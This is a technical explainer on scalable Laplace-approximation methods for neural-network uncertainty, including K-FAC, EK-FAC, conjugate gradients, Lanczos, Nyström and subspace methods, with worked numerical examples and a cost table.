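E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

If A denotes E[aaᵀ] and B denotes N · E[ggᵀ], the layer's block is approximately A ⊗ B. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a block with a trillion entries, whereas A and B have a million each. K-FAC also sets all interactions between layers to zero.

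The replacement is exact if products of activations are uncorrelated with products of gradients across the training set. Martens and Grosse call it a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions. They show that the error depends only on higher-order statistics that vanish when activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, but they don't explain why this should be nearly true in real networks. In a small digit classifier, the approximation still reproduced the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix.

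Dangel and colleagues list cases in which K-FAC gives the block exactly, which are useful for testing software. In these cases, either the activations or the gradients are the same for every example. Examples are a dataset with a single example, and regression with squared loss in a network without activation functions, where the derivatives of the output with respect to s do not depend on the input. For the same reason, K-FAC is also exact for the final layer of any regression network with squared loss. Sampled labels don't cause an error by themselves, because the activations do not depend on the label.

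### K-FAC with one weight and two examples

With a single weight, the activation a and the gradient g are numbers, and K-FAC's error is easy to compute by hand. The examples in this section average over the data instead of summing, and use a prior precision of 1. Suppose a and g are both 2 on the first training example and both 0 on the second. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², both of which are 2, and gets 4. The variance should be 1/(8 + 1) = 1/9, but K-FAC gives 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5.

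Suppose the gradient is 0 on the first example and 2 on the second. The weight then receives an input only on the example where its output has no effect on the loss. The true curvature is 0, so the variance should be 1, as under the prior. The two averages K-FAC uses are the same as before, so it again gives a variance of 1/5.

| Gradients on the two examples | True curvature | K-FAC curvature | True variance | K-FAC variance |
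|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 8 | 4 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |

K-FAC can therefore make an error bar too wide or too narrow. With N examples, it can underestimate the curvature of a single weight by at most a factor of N, which happens when only one example has both a non-zero activation and a non-zero gradient. It can overestimate the curvature by any factor, since the true value may be zero. Hong and colleagues similarly note that, for whole layers, K-FAC cannot represent input patterns that jointly produce high activations and large error signals.

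### Inverting the product and sampling from it

The inverse of a Kronecker product A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs requires inverting two matrices with 1,000 rows instead of one with a million. Multiplying by the inverse also takes little computation, because applying A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹ to a stacked matrix V gives the stacked matrix B⁻¹VA⁻¹.

Leaving the prior aside for the moment, the layer's weights have a matrix-normal distribution, which is a Gaussian over matrices with one covariance matrix for rows and another for columns. The covariance between Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is (B⁻¹)ᵢₖ(A⁻¹)ⱼₗ. To sample, one computes the Cholesky factors A = L_A L_Aᵀ and B = L_B L_Bᵀ, fills a matrix E of the same shape as W with independent standard Gaussian numbers, and sets

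W = W₀ + L_B⁻ᵀ E L_A⁻¹

where W₀ is the trained weight matrix. The calculation never forms the large covariance.

The linearised variance of a prediction also has a short formula, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, use for the boxes that a driving system draws around nearby objects. Each layer contributes

(aᵀA⁻¹a)(gᵀB⁻¹g)

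Here a comes from the new input, and g is now the derivative of the predicted number with respect to the layer's output. The layers' contributions add up because K-FAC ignores covariance between layers. A layer contributes a lot if its activations point in a direction that was rare in training and the prediction is sensitive to its output in a direction that was also rare.

This formula needs a separate backward pass for every output, and each box has nine outputs (position, size, angle and velocity). Zhang and colleagues therefore draw a fixed number k of weight changes from the K-FAC posterior, move the trained weights a small step along each one, and measure how much the outputs change. The spread of these changes, divided by the step size, estimates the linearised covariance, and k + 1 runs of the network are enough for all boxes. Their Fisher matrix is the empirical Fisher because its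 formula uses observed labels.

### Adding the prior precision

With the prior included, the matrix to invert is A ⊗ B + τI. Optimisation researchers call the added term damping. The sum is not generally a Kronecker product, so it can no longer be inverted by just inverting A and B separately.

A ⊗ B + τI can be inverted exactly using the eigenvectors of A and B. Let αⱼ and βᵢ be the eigenvalues of A and B, and let the columns of U_A and U_B be their eigenvectors. Then A ⊗ B has eigenvalues αⱼβᵢ and eigenvectors U_A ⊗ U_B. Adding τI raises every eigenvalue by τ and does not change the eigenvectors, so the posterior variances along them are 1/(αⱼβᵢ + τ). A posterior sample is W₀ + U_B Z U_Aᵀ, where the entries of Z are independent zero-mean Gaussian variables with these variances.

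A common shortcut adds damping to each factor separately:

(A + π√τ I) ⊗ (B + (√τ/π) I)

The constant π, which is not the number 3.14, balances the two factors. Martens and Grosse recommend setting it to the square root of the ratio of A's average eigenvalue to B's. The result is a single Kronecker product, but multiplying it out gives two unwanted terms, π√τ I ⊗ B and (√τ/π) A ⊗ I. Neither has negative eigenvalues, so the shortcut can only reduce the variances. In the one-weight example, it gives a precision of (2 + 1)(2 + 1) = 9 instead of 5. The value 9 happens to be correct when the gradients are 2 and 0, but it is further than 5 from the correct value when they are 0 and 2.

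Martens and Grosse found that the shortcut often trained networks better than exact damping, for reasons they called "somewhat mysterious". That result concerns optimisation and is not evidence that the shortcut gives better error bars. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer suggest using exact damping for the Laplace approximation.

Another option is to search for the two factors that best fit the whole sum. *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Schnaus, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the posterior from one dataset as the prior for the next, so the precision matrix is the sum of two K-FAC matrices and a multiple of the identity. The method looks for the single product L ⊗ R with the smallest total squared difference from this sum. Rearranging the entries turns this into the standard problem of approximating a matrix by the outer product of two vectors.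 The algorithm starts from a random L, computes the best R for it, then the best L for that R, and repeats until the factors stop changing.

The same procedure could in principle fit a layer's exact block, which is also a sum of Kronecker products. For a single weight, it would recover the true curvature, 8 or 0, so K-FAC's product of averages is not generally the closest Kronecker product.

A close fit to the precision matrix does not ensure a close fit to its inverse, though. Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, in which both A and B have eigenvalues 10 and 0, and let τ be 1. The variances along the four eigenvectors are then:

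| Eigenvalues of A and B | Exact damping | Damping each factor | Best-fitting product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0083 | 0.0099 |
| 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.99 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

Damping each factor makes the variance eleven times too small in two directions that the data do not constrain. The best-fitting product is almost right in those two directions, but it gives a variance of 99 in the last direction, where the prior alone would give 1. The precision in that direction should be 1 but is about 0.01. This error of 0.99 is tiny next to the largest precision, 101, so it barely affects the fit, but inverting the matrix turns it into an error of 98 in the variance.

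### Layers that use the same weights many times

The derivation so far assumes that each weight matrix acts once per example. But a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, applies the same matrix to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch of an image. With T positions, the gradient for one example is a sum of outer products, Σₜgₜaₜᵀ, so the curvature includes products between different positions, which the basic K-FAC formula does not cover.

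Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, describe two ways to apply K-FAC to layers that share weights across positions. K-FAC-expand treats each position as a separate example, so the sums for A and B run over all positions and products between positions disappear. K-FAC-reduce first averages the activations over the positions and sums the gradients, then applies ordinary K-FAC to the resulting pair of vectors for each example.

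The right variant depends on the form of the loss. A translation model has a loss term for every token, so K-FAC-expand fits. An image classifier that pools all positions into one prediction has one loss term per image, so K-FAC-reduce fits. Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that, for networks without activation functions, each variant is exact in its own setting under the same conditions as ordinary K-FAC.

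K-FAC-expand and K-FAC-reduce can give different results even with a single weight, one example and two positions. If the network pools its positions, so that the gradient is 1 at both, and the activations are 1 and −1, the contributions from the two positions cancel and the weight's true curvature is 0. K-FAC-reduce gives 0 because the average activation is 0, while K-FAC-expand gives 1 × 2 = 2. If the activations are instead 2 and 0 and the gradients are also 2 and 0, the true curvature is 4² = 16, while K-FAC-expand gives 8 and K-FAC-reduce gives 4.

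Either variant can run on any of these networks, and K-FAC-reduce usually needs less computation. Earlier studies of transformers used K-FAC-expand without discussing the choice. Eschenhagen and colleagues saw little difference between the two variants when training a vision transformer and a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input. They also used K-FAC-reduce to speed up the choice of weight decay by marginal likelihood, which relies on the Laplace approximation. These results show faster training and model selection but don't establish which variant gives better error bars.

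### Correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC takes the curvature along each of its eigenvectors to be a product αⱼβᵢ. George and colleagues' EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one from the data. After computing A and B, it goes through the data again, rotates each example's gradient into the eigenvector coordinates as U_Bᵀ(gaᵀ)U_A, squares every entry and averages over the examples. This gives one corrected eigenvalue per weight. Exact damping adds τ to each, and sampling uses the corrected values in place of αⱼβᵢ.

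The one-weight example has only one direction, so EK-FAC recovers the true curvatures of 8 and 0. EK-FAC can also correct the eigenvalues in layers that reuse their weights, if the software rotates each training example's total gradient instead of treating each position separately.

George and colleagues prove that, for fixed eigenvectors, EK-FAC's eigenvalues minimize the sum of squared differences between the entries of the approximation and those of the true block. EK-FAC is therefore never further from the block than K-FAC by this measure. They add that this doesn't guarantee a better result after inversion.

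EK-FAC cannot change the eigenvectors, and these can be wrong. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and two training examples with activations (2, 1) and (2, −1). Suppose that the gradient is 2 on the first example and 0 on the second, for instance because a ReLU after the layer is off. Only the first example constrains the weights, and the true block is

[8 4; 4 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its curvature is 10 along the direction (2, 1) and 0 along (1, −2). K-FAC's factor A averages over both activations, so the off-diagonal entries cancel and A = diag(4, 1). The average squared gradient is 2, which gives a K-FAC block of diag(8, 2). EK-FAC measures the curvature along the same axes, finds 8 and 2 again, and changes nothing.

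K-FAC and EK-FAC thus give the wrong variances. If a prediction depends on the weights through (2, 1), its exact variance is 0.45, but both methods give 0.78. If it depends on them through (1, −2), the exact variance is 5, but both give 1.44. EK-FAC doesn't fix these errors because it sets the interactions between the rotated coordinates to zero. Hong and colleagues note that EK-FAC's correction rescales the coordinates but does not rotate them, although they found that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues mattered most in their small networks.

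The Kronecker coordinates are still usually better than the original ones. George and colleagues found that gradient entries in a small digit classifier were far less correlated after rotation into these coordinates. Daxberger and colleagues mention a variant that saves space by keeping only a low-rank part of the Kronecker factors.

### Keeping the full block for each layer

Storing each layer's entire block avoids the Kronecker approximation and, in the last example, would give the exact variances of 0.45 and 5. The inverse of a block-diagonal matrix consists of the inverses of its blocks, so the blocks can be inverted in parallel and samples can be drawn layer by layer using Cholesky factors. However, the block for the layer with a million weights would have a trillion entries. This restricts the method to small networks and to experiments that measure the error of approximations needing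 less memory and computation.

Full blocks still leave out every interaction between layers. The missing part for layers i and j is ΣₙJᵢᵀΛₙJⱼ, where Jᵢ and Jⱼ are the Jacobians of the outputs with respect to each layer's weights. It is large when changes to the two layers move the outputs in similar ways. The two-weight network is an extreme case because each layer has one weight and both have the same effect on the output. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the full GGN gives a variance of 0.67 at x = 1, but the block-diagonal version gives 1.0 because it doesn't account for a rise in one weight offsetting a fall in the other.

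Hong and colleagues review the case for ignoring these interactions. In networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss, each interaction contains a factor p(1 − p), where p is a predicted probability, so it shrinks as the network becomes confident. The diagonal blocks of the GGN contain the same kind of factor, so the interactions become small relative to the prior precision but not necessarily relative to the blocks. A separate result shows that in randomly initialised networks, the ratio of the interactions to the blocks vanishes as the number of classes grows. Both arguments are for shallow networks, and Hong and colleagues caution that deeper ones need further study.

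Martens and Grosse also developed a version of K-FAC that keeps interactions between adjacent layers. It sets the blocks that link non-adjacent layers to zero in the inverse instead of in the matrix. In their example network, the inverse nearly had this pattern, but the matrix did not. This version is more complicated, and they knew of no efficient way to add exact damping to it, so they damped each factor separately. Methods based on matrix-vector products can include the interactions between all layers because they never store the matrix.

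## How can uncertainty be computed without ever storing the matrix?

The variance of a linearised prediction, J(x)(G + τI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, does not require the inverse matrix itself. It requires only the result of applying the inverse to the rows of J(x). Iterative algorithms find that result by multiplying the precision matrix

M = G + τI

by one vector after another, and automatic differentiation supplies each product without building M. These methods assume nothing about blocks or Kronecker factors, so they keep the interactions between all the weights. Their errors come from stopping after a limited number of products, and several of them then report too little uncertainty in directions they never reached.

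### Multiplying by the GGN in two passes

The GGN is the sum of JₙᵀΛₙJₙ over the training examples, so its product with a vector v can be computed from right to left. Jₙv is the rate at which the outputs change when the weights move along v. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes it in one pass through the network by carrying a rate of change alongside every intermediate value. The result, u, has one entry per output, and multiplying it by Λₙ is easy. For cross-entropy, Λₙu is p times u, entry by entry, minus p times the number pᵀu. A reverse-mode pass, the backward pass used in training, then multiplies by Jₙᵀ. Summing over the examples gives Gv, and adding τv gives Mv.

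A small example is the network w₁w₂x with w₁ = w₂ = 1, squared loss and one data point at x = 1. For v = (1, 0), the forward pass gives 1, because the output rises at the same rate as w₁. Λ is 1, so the backward pass returns (1, 1). This is the first column of the GGN, whose four entries are all 1.

A matrix-vector product takes about twice as much computation as a gradient, according to Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*. Recovering the whole matrix column by column would take one product per weight, so a practical method must use far fewer. Krämer, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradients of Functions of Large Matrices* that the number rarely exceeds a few hundred or a few thousand. The products are accurate. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* compared them with an explicit GGN for a network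 of 2,701 weights and found differences of about 10⁻⁸.

### Conjugate gradients for one prediction

For a network with one output, let j be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The variance is jᵀM⁻¹j, which can be computed by solving Mz = j for z and then taking jᵀz. The conjugate gradient method finds z by minimising ½zᵀMz − jᵀz. It starts at z = 0 and moves along j until the quadratic stops falling. Each later step moves along the remaining error, j − Mz, adjusted so that it does not undo the earlier steps. Every step takes one product with M, and the method stores only a few vectors.

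In the linear model with nine observations at (1, 0), M is diag(10, 1), and the exact variance at the input (1, 1) is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The first conjugate-gradient step has length jᵀj/jᵀMj = 2/11 and gives an estimate of 0.36. The second step reaches the exact solution z = (0.1, 1), which gives 1.1. Each step adds a positive amount to the estimate, so stopping early always makes the error bar too narrow.

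The number of steps depends on the ratio κ of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Each step multiplies the standard error bound by about (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), which is 0.82 for κ = 100 and 0.98 for κ = 10,000. A larger prior precision raises the smallest eigenvalue and so speeds up the calculation.

A classifier needs one solve per class for every new input, which is too slow for routine use but valuable as a reference. Fifen and colleagues used conjugate gradients to compute predictive covariances for an image classifier with 672,890 weights, whose M was too large to invert directly. They ran the solver until the relative error in Mz = j was below one in a million, then compared other approximations with the result.

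### Drawing samples by solving a regression problem

Posterior samples, unlike the solution for one input, serve every input. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace*, obtain each sample by fitting the linearised network to random noise. They draw a weight vector z₀ from the prior, which has covariance I/τ, and noise εₙ with covariance Λₙ⁻¹ for each training example. They then minimise

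½ Σₙ (Jₙz − εₙ)ᵀΛₙ(Jₙz − εₙ) + (τ/2)‖z − z₀‖²

The minimum is at z = M⁻¹(τz₀ + ΣₙJₙᵀΛₙεₙ). The prior draw contributes τI to the covariance of the sum in parentheses and the noise contributes G, so the sum has covariance M. Then z has covariance M⁻¹MM⁻¹ = M⁻¹, the same as the Laplace approximation, so θ₀ + z is a sample from the Laplace posterior.

In the linear model, this gives z₁ = (z₀₁ + Σₙεₙ)/10, with variance (1 + 9)/100 = 0.1. The data do not affect the second weight, so z₂ = z₀₂ and its variance stays at 1. An optimiser that starts from z₀ and takes small steps therefore has the right variance in flat directions from the beginning. Stopping it early leaves the variance too large in the steep directions, which is the opposite of the error with conjugate gradients.

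Large datasets force the optimiser to work on small batches, and noise is hard to fit, so the batch gradients vary a great deal. Antorán and colleagues move the noise out of the data term:

½ Σₙ (Jₙz)ᵀΛₙ(Jₙz) + (τ/2)‖z − z′‖², with z′ = z₀ + (1/τ)ΣₙJₙᵀΛₙεₙ

The new form has the same minimum. Its randomness is in the second term, whose gradient is exact at every step after one pass through the data to compute z′. This provably makes the batch gradients less variable at the start of optimisation. The advantage lasts to the end if 2τγ exceeds the sum of G's eigenvalues, where γ = Σᵢλᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. In the linear model, γ is 0.9 and 2τγ is 1.8, well below the eigenvalue sum of 9, so the new form would lose its advantage near the solution. It keeps the advantage when the prior is strong compared with the curvature.

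The samples also help to set the prior precision τ. The average of zᵀGz over samples estimates γ, and MacKay's update replaces τ with γ/‖θ̄‖², where θ̄ is the linearised model's best-fitting weight vector. In the example, this moves τ from 1 to 0.9/1.8² = 0.28 and then to 0.26, the peak of the evidence, without computing a determinant. Normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights before them, so the evidence has no well-defined optimum under a single shared prior precision. Antorán and colleagues solve this by making each weight's prior precision proportional to its diagonal entry in the GGN.

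They predict by computing f(x, θ₀) + J(x)z for each sample z, which takes one forward-mode pass regardless of the number of network outputs. They found that far fewer samples than classes were enough, whereas building J(x) for a classifier with 1,000 classes would take 1,000 backward passes per image.

### The Lanczos algorithm

The Lanczos algorithm builds a small matrix that represents M on a few chosen directions. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length one, computes Mq₁ and subtracts the part that lies along q₁. Scaling the remainder to length one gives q₂. Each later step multiplies the newest vector by M and subtracts the parts along the two most recent vectors. In exact arithmetic, the remainder is already perpendicular to all the earlier vectors.

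After k steps, the vectors form the columns of a matrix Q, and the algorithm has produced the k × k matrix T = QᵀMQ, which is zero except on the diagonal and directly beside it. The low-rank approximation is M ≈ QTQᵀ. Repeated multiplication by M amplifies the directions that M stretches most, so the largest eigenvalues of T soon approach those of M.

The same run gives an approximation to any smooth function of M applied to the starting vector v, as Krämer and colleagues explain:

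f(M)v ≈ ‖v‖ Q f(T)e₁, with e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0)

When f is the inverse, this procedure solves a linear system. When f is the inverse square root, it turns a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers into a posterior sample. When f is the logarithm, it gives the log-determinant in the evidence, because log det M is the average of vᵀlog(M)v over random vectors v with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Krämer and colleagues derived efficient gradients for the whole procedure, so an optimiser can use them to tune the prior precision.

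Rounding errors gradually cause the vectors to lose their orthogonality. The usual remedy is to re-orthogonalize each new vector against all the earlier ones, which requires storing every column of Q, each with one entry per weight.

### Compressing the Lanczos vectors

Miani and colleagues run the version of Lanczos that holds only three long vectors at a time, and they store a compressed copy of each one as it appears. The compression flips the signs of random entries, takes a Fourier transform and keeps a random selection of the results. With high probability, this operation, written as a matrix S, nearly preserves the lengths of all vectors in a low-dimensional subspace.

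After the last step, the method makes the short vectors perpendicular to each other and stores them as U_S. The main theoretical result is that this gives almost the same answer as making the long vectors perpendicular first and then compressing them. The length of the compressed vectors grows with the number of directions k and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, but only logarithmically with the number of weights.

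The resulting score is not quite the Laplace variance. It treats the k steepest directions as known and every other direction as equally unknown:

score(x) = ‖j‖² − ‖U_Sᵀ(Sj)‖²

In the linear model with k = 1, the score is close to 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), where the Laplace variances are 0.1 and 1. The score is least reliable for familiar inputs, where it is the difference between two almost equal numbers. If j has length 1 and the explored directions account for 99% of its squared length, the true score is 0.01, and an error of 0.01 in the projected length changes the computed score by 0.02. Such errors matter little for flagging unusual inputs, because their scores are large.

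Skipping the correction during the run also makes Lanczos less stable when M's eigenvalues differ widely. Miani and colleagues therefore offer a variant that first finds some of the steepest directions with the ordinary method and stores them in full, then runs the compressed method on the rest of the matrix.

### Exchanging weights for training examples

A standard identity for matrix inverses expresses the same variance in terms of training examples. Define the kernel k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, which measures how similarly two predictions respond to changes in the weights. If X denotes all the training inputs and Λ collects the matrices Λₙ, then

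V(x) = (1/τ)[k(x, x) − k(x, X)(τΛ⁻¹ + k(X, X))⁻¹k(X, x)]

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. In the linear model, an input at (0, 1) has a kernel value of zero with every training input, so its variance stays at 1. At (1, 0), the data reduce the variance by 0.9, to 0.1.

The matrix in the middle has one row for every output of every training example, so 50,000 images in ten classes give 500,000 rows. This is an advantage when there are few training outputs. Antorán and colleagues used the same exchange to sample from an image-reconstruction network with two million weights and 251,000 output pixels. When there are many training outputs, the matrix itself has to be approximated.

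Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use the Nyström method, which estimates a kernel's main components from a sample. They pick training inputs at random, choose one output for each and compute the gradients of those outputs. The inner products of the gradients form a small matrix, and its top K eigenvectors give K perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_K in weight space. Each input then has the features

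φ(x) = [J(x)v₁, …, J(x)v_K]

which take K forward-mode passes. The variance becomes φ(x)[Σₙφ(xₙ)ᵀΛₙφ(xₙ) + τI]⁻¹φ(x)ᵀ, so the only matrix to invert has K rows. Deng and colleagues suggest a K below about 100.

This formula is the Laplace approximation restricted to the directions v₁ to v_K, with all others held fixed. In the linear model, every training gradient is (1, 0), so the input (0, 1) has a feature of zero and therefore a variance of zero. The exact formula gives a variance of 1 there because it keeps the prior term k(x, x) in full, whereas the approximation replaces that term too.

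### The truncation problem

The Lanczos approximation QT⁻¹Qᵀ fails in the same way. If the algorithm starts along (1, 0) in the linear model, multiplying that vector by M only scales it by 10, so nothing remains after the subtraction and the algorithm stops with T = 10. The approximate covariance is diag(0.1, 0), which gives a variance of 0 at (0, 1) instead of 1.

Conjugate gradients give the right answer for this input in one step because they start from the input's own gradient and so explore the directions on which that prediction depends. A Lanczos covariance uses one starting vector for all inputs. A random starting vector would reach both directions of the small model in two steps, but a network with a million weights has far too many directions to explore.

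Low-rank methods usually rely on the GGN's eigenvalues falling off very quickly. Miani and colleagues report roughly exponential decay, so the error of a rank-k approximation of G shrinks exponentially with k. In the inverse, however, the directions with the smallest eigenvalues have the largest variances. Suppose a million-weight network has curvature 999 in 100 directions and zero in the rest, with a prior precision of 1. A rank-100 approximation reproduces G exactly, but an inverse restricted to those 100 directions has a total variance of 0.1, while the true total is about 999,900.

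### Restoring the missing variance

The simplest repair gives every unexplored direction its prior variance:

Σ ≈ QT⁻¹Qᵀ + (1/τ)(I − QQᵀ)

This repair is exact in both the million-weight example and the linear model started along (1, 0), and it needs no more products with M. Adding (1/τ)(k(x, x) − φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ) to the Nyström variance has the same effect. The repair overstates the variance in any unexplored direction that has some curvature, by a factor of two if that curvature equals τ.

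Fifen and colleagues base their correction on a well-known property of the Lanczos run. In the basis of explored and unexplored directions, a single number, β, links the two groups by connecting the last explored direction to the next one. β is the length of the remainder at the last step. Truncation sets it to zero, but keeping it when inverting the matrix raises the variance in both groups and makes them correlated.

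Suppose Lanczos takes one step in the linear model, starting from the direction (1, 1). M has 5.5 in both diagonal entries and β = 4.5 off the diagonal in the basis of (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length one. The table gives the resulting variances.

| Covariance after one step from (1, 1) | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Truncated inverse | 0.09 | 0.09 |
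| Truncated inverse plus prior variance | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Both diagonal entries inverted, β ignored | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Both diagonal entries inverted, β included | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Only the last version distinguishes the familiar input from the unfamiliar one. It is exact here because there is just one unexplored direction.

A real network has many unexplored directions, so Fifen and colleagues treat the boundary separately from the rest. The link through β is a rank-one term in M and becomes a 2 × 2 block in the inverse, which they keep. All remaining directions get one shared variance, chosen to give the correct total variance. To estimate that total, they draw random vectors, remove the explored part of each, and start a short Lanczos run from the remainder. The top-left entry of the small inverse matrix, multiplied by the remainder's squared length, estimates the total, and they average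 these estimates over the vectors. Another short run from the boundary direction corrects the total for β, and one conjugate gradient solve finds the unexplored direction that β affects.

Each short run must remove the explored directions again at every step, because otherwise the vectors can drift back towards them and spoil the estimate. Provably, the bias falls exponentially with the length of the runs and the sampling variance falls in inverse proportion to their number. This estimator is called projected stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

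A shared variance works well only if the unexplored directions have similar curvature. Fifen and colleagues' error bound grows with the spread of that curvature, and their tests on matrices with rapidly decaying eigenvalues confirm the weakness. Using the prior variance for these directions is simpler and can be more accurate. In their 672,890-weight classifier, a subspace built with K-FAC plus prior variance was closer to the exact posterior than their own method at up to 100 directions, but not at 200. They computed the GGN from only 200 images with ten outputs each, so at most 2,000 directions had any curvature and the prior variance was right for nearly all the unexplored ones. Users can check for this situation by comparing the estimated shared variance with the prior variance, 1/τ. The ratio was 0.999 in that network and between 0.93 and 0.98 in a smaller one, where their method was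 closer to the exact posterior at every subspace size.

### The best subspace of a given size

If a method can afford only s directions, the steepest ones are not the best choice for error bars. Faller and Martin, in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, search for the subspace whose predictive covariance is closest to the full one on a given set of inputs. Let J_X be the Jacobian for all those inputs together, and let U hold the top s eigenvectors of the full predictive covariance J_XM⁻¹J_Xᵀ. They prove that the best directions are the columns of

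P = M⁻¹J_XᵀU

and that no other subspace of that size does as well, provided that the eigenvalues just inside and just outside the cut-off differ. The resulting covariance keeps the s largest components of predictive variance and loses the rest.

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the linear model, the best single direction is θ₂, which the data do not determine. A low-rank approximation of the GGN would keep θ₁ instead. Adding prior variance outside the best subspace is a mistake because it would give θ₁ a variance of 1, ten times too much.

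The theorem is a benchmark rather than a usable method, because computing P requires M⁻¹ and the inputs of interest. The practical version approximates M⁻¹ with K-FAC or a diagonal matrix and finds the directions from a sample of training inputs. It then computes the posterior within those directions from the GGN itself, in batches. It still needs the eigenvectors of a matrix with one row for each output of each sampled input, so Faller and Martin restricted ImageNet to ten classes.

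They also propose a way to compare subspaces when the full covariance cannot be computed. No subspace can have more total predictive variance than the full model, so a larger total indicates a better subspace. In their tests this ranking mostly agreed with the KL divergence from the full Laplace prediction. It also revealed a failure in the method that selects the individual weights with the largest diagonal variance estimates, which had a total of zero on every regression dataset. The comparison is valid only for subspaces, because a method that adds variance outside its explored directions can exceed the true total, as Fifen and colleagues' method did slightly on their smaller network.

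*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* keeps only the highest-curvature directions of the GGN, which it finds with Lanczos. To get useful error bars from them, it divides the data term by the number of training examples, so the variance along a direction no longer shrinks as the dataset grows. The method adds directions one at a time, refits the prior variance each time, and stops when its 90% intervals contain at least 90% of held-out observations.

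On a one-dimensional regression problem, two directions were enough with either 50 or 1,000 training points, while the standard scaling needed 31 and 43 respectively. With linearised predictions and the standard scaling, nominal 95% intervals covered only about 40% of the held-out data at 1,000 training points, even with the maximum of 50 directions. Truncation explains this well, since with that much data the steep directions have little variance left and the omitted directions are given none.

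Dividing by the number of examples widens the intervals but does not restore the missing directions. In the linear model with one direction, it raises the variance at (1, 0) from 0.1 to 0.5 but leaves the variance at (0, 1) at 0. Testing on held-out data that resemble the training data cannot detect this gap. The intervals are best understood as calibrated for inputs like the training data, and they no longer come from the usual Bayesian posterior.

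### Software

In PyTorch, curvlinops represents the Hessian, the GGN and the Fisher matrix as objects that multiply vectors, and it includes an inverse based on conjugate gradients. Weber and colleagues' laplax does the same in JAX and can turn GGN-vector products into full, diagonal or low-rank Laplace approximations. Krämer and colleagues' matfree, also for JAX, supplies the Lanczos algorithm and its gradients for any matrix that a program can multiply by a vector. With any low-rank option, users should check which variance the software assigns outside the retained directions, because zero and 1/τ lead to opposite conclusions about unfamiliar inputs.

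## How much memory and compute does each method need as models grow?

A method that produces error bars in seconds for a network with ten thousand weights may be unusable at ten million, for reasons that differ by method. Storing the full Hessian takes too much memory. Conjugate gradients need very little memory but must start from scratch for every prediction.

The table gives the compute or memory each method needs to fit the curvature, store it, invert it and make one prediction. A prediction here means computing the linearised variance of every output at one new input. P is the number of weights, N the number of training examples and C the number of outputs. A layer with m inputs and q outputs has mq weights, and Σ sums over layers. One forward or backward pass for one example takes about P operations. The entries leave out constant and logarithmic factors and assume one sampled label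 per training example. In a language model, every token counts as an example.

| Method | Fitting | Storing | Inverting | One prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | NP² | P² | P³ | CP² |
| One exact block per layer | NΣ(mq)² | Σ(mq)² | Σ(mq)³ | CΣ(mq)² |
| Diagonal | NP | P | P | CP |
| K-FAC | NP + NΣ(m² + q²) | Σ(m² + q²) | Σ(m³ + q³) | CΣmq(m + q) |
| EK-FAC | as K-FAC, plus NΣmq(m + q) | Σ(m² + q² + mq) | Σ(m³ + q³) | CΣmq(m + q) |
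| Last layer, exact block | NP + N(mC)² | (mC)² | (mC)³ | P + Cm² |
| Last layer, K-FAC | NP + N(m² + C²) | m² + C² | m³ + C³ | P + m² + C² |
| Subnetwork of s weights | NP + Ns² | s² | s³ | CP + Cs² |
| Conjugate gradients, t steps | none | P | none | CtNP |
| S samples, t passes over the data | StNP | SP | none | SP |
| Lanczos, k directions | kNP + k²P | kP | k | (C + k)P |
| Compressed Lanczos, vectors of length r | kNP + k²r | kr | none | CP + Ckr |
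| Kernel on b training examples, one output | b²P | bP | b³ | bP + b² |

Immer and colleagues give the costs of the kernel method and of inverting the full and diagonal matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the costs of storing and inverting K-FAC and EK-FAC. The other entries come from counting the operations in each algorithm. The two Lanczos rows include the cost of computing the prior variance outside the explored directions, which takes one gradient per output.

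### How far the exact matrix goes

At 4 bytes per entry, the full curvature matrix for 10,000 weights takes 400 MB, and inverting it takes about 10¹² operations, which is easy on an ordinary computer. For 100,000 weights, the matrix takes 40 GB, near the memory limit of a single GPU. For a million weights, it takes 4 TB, and inverting it takes about 10¹⁸ operations.

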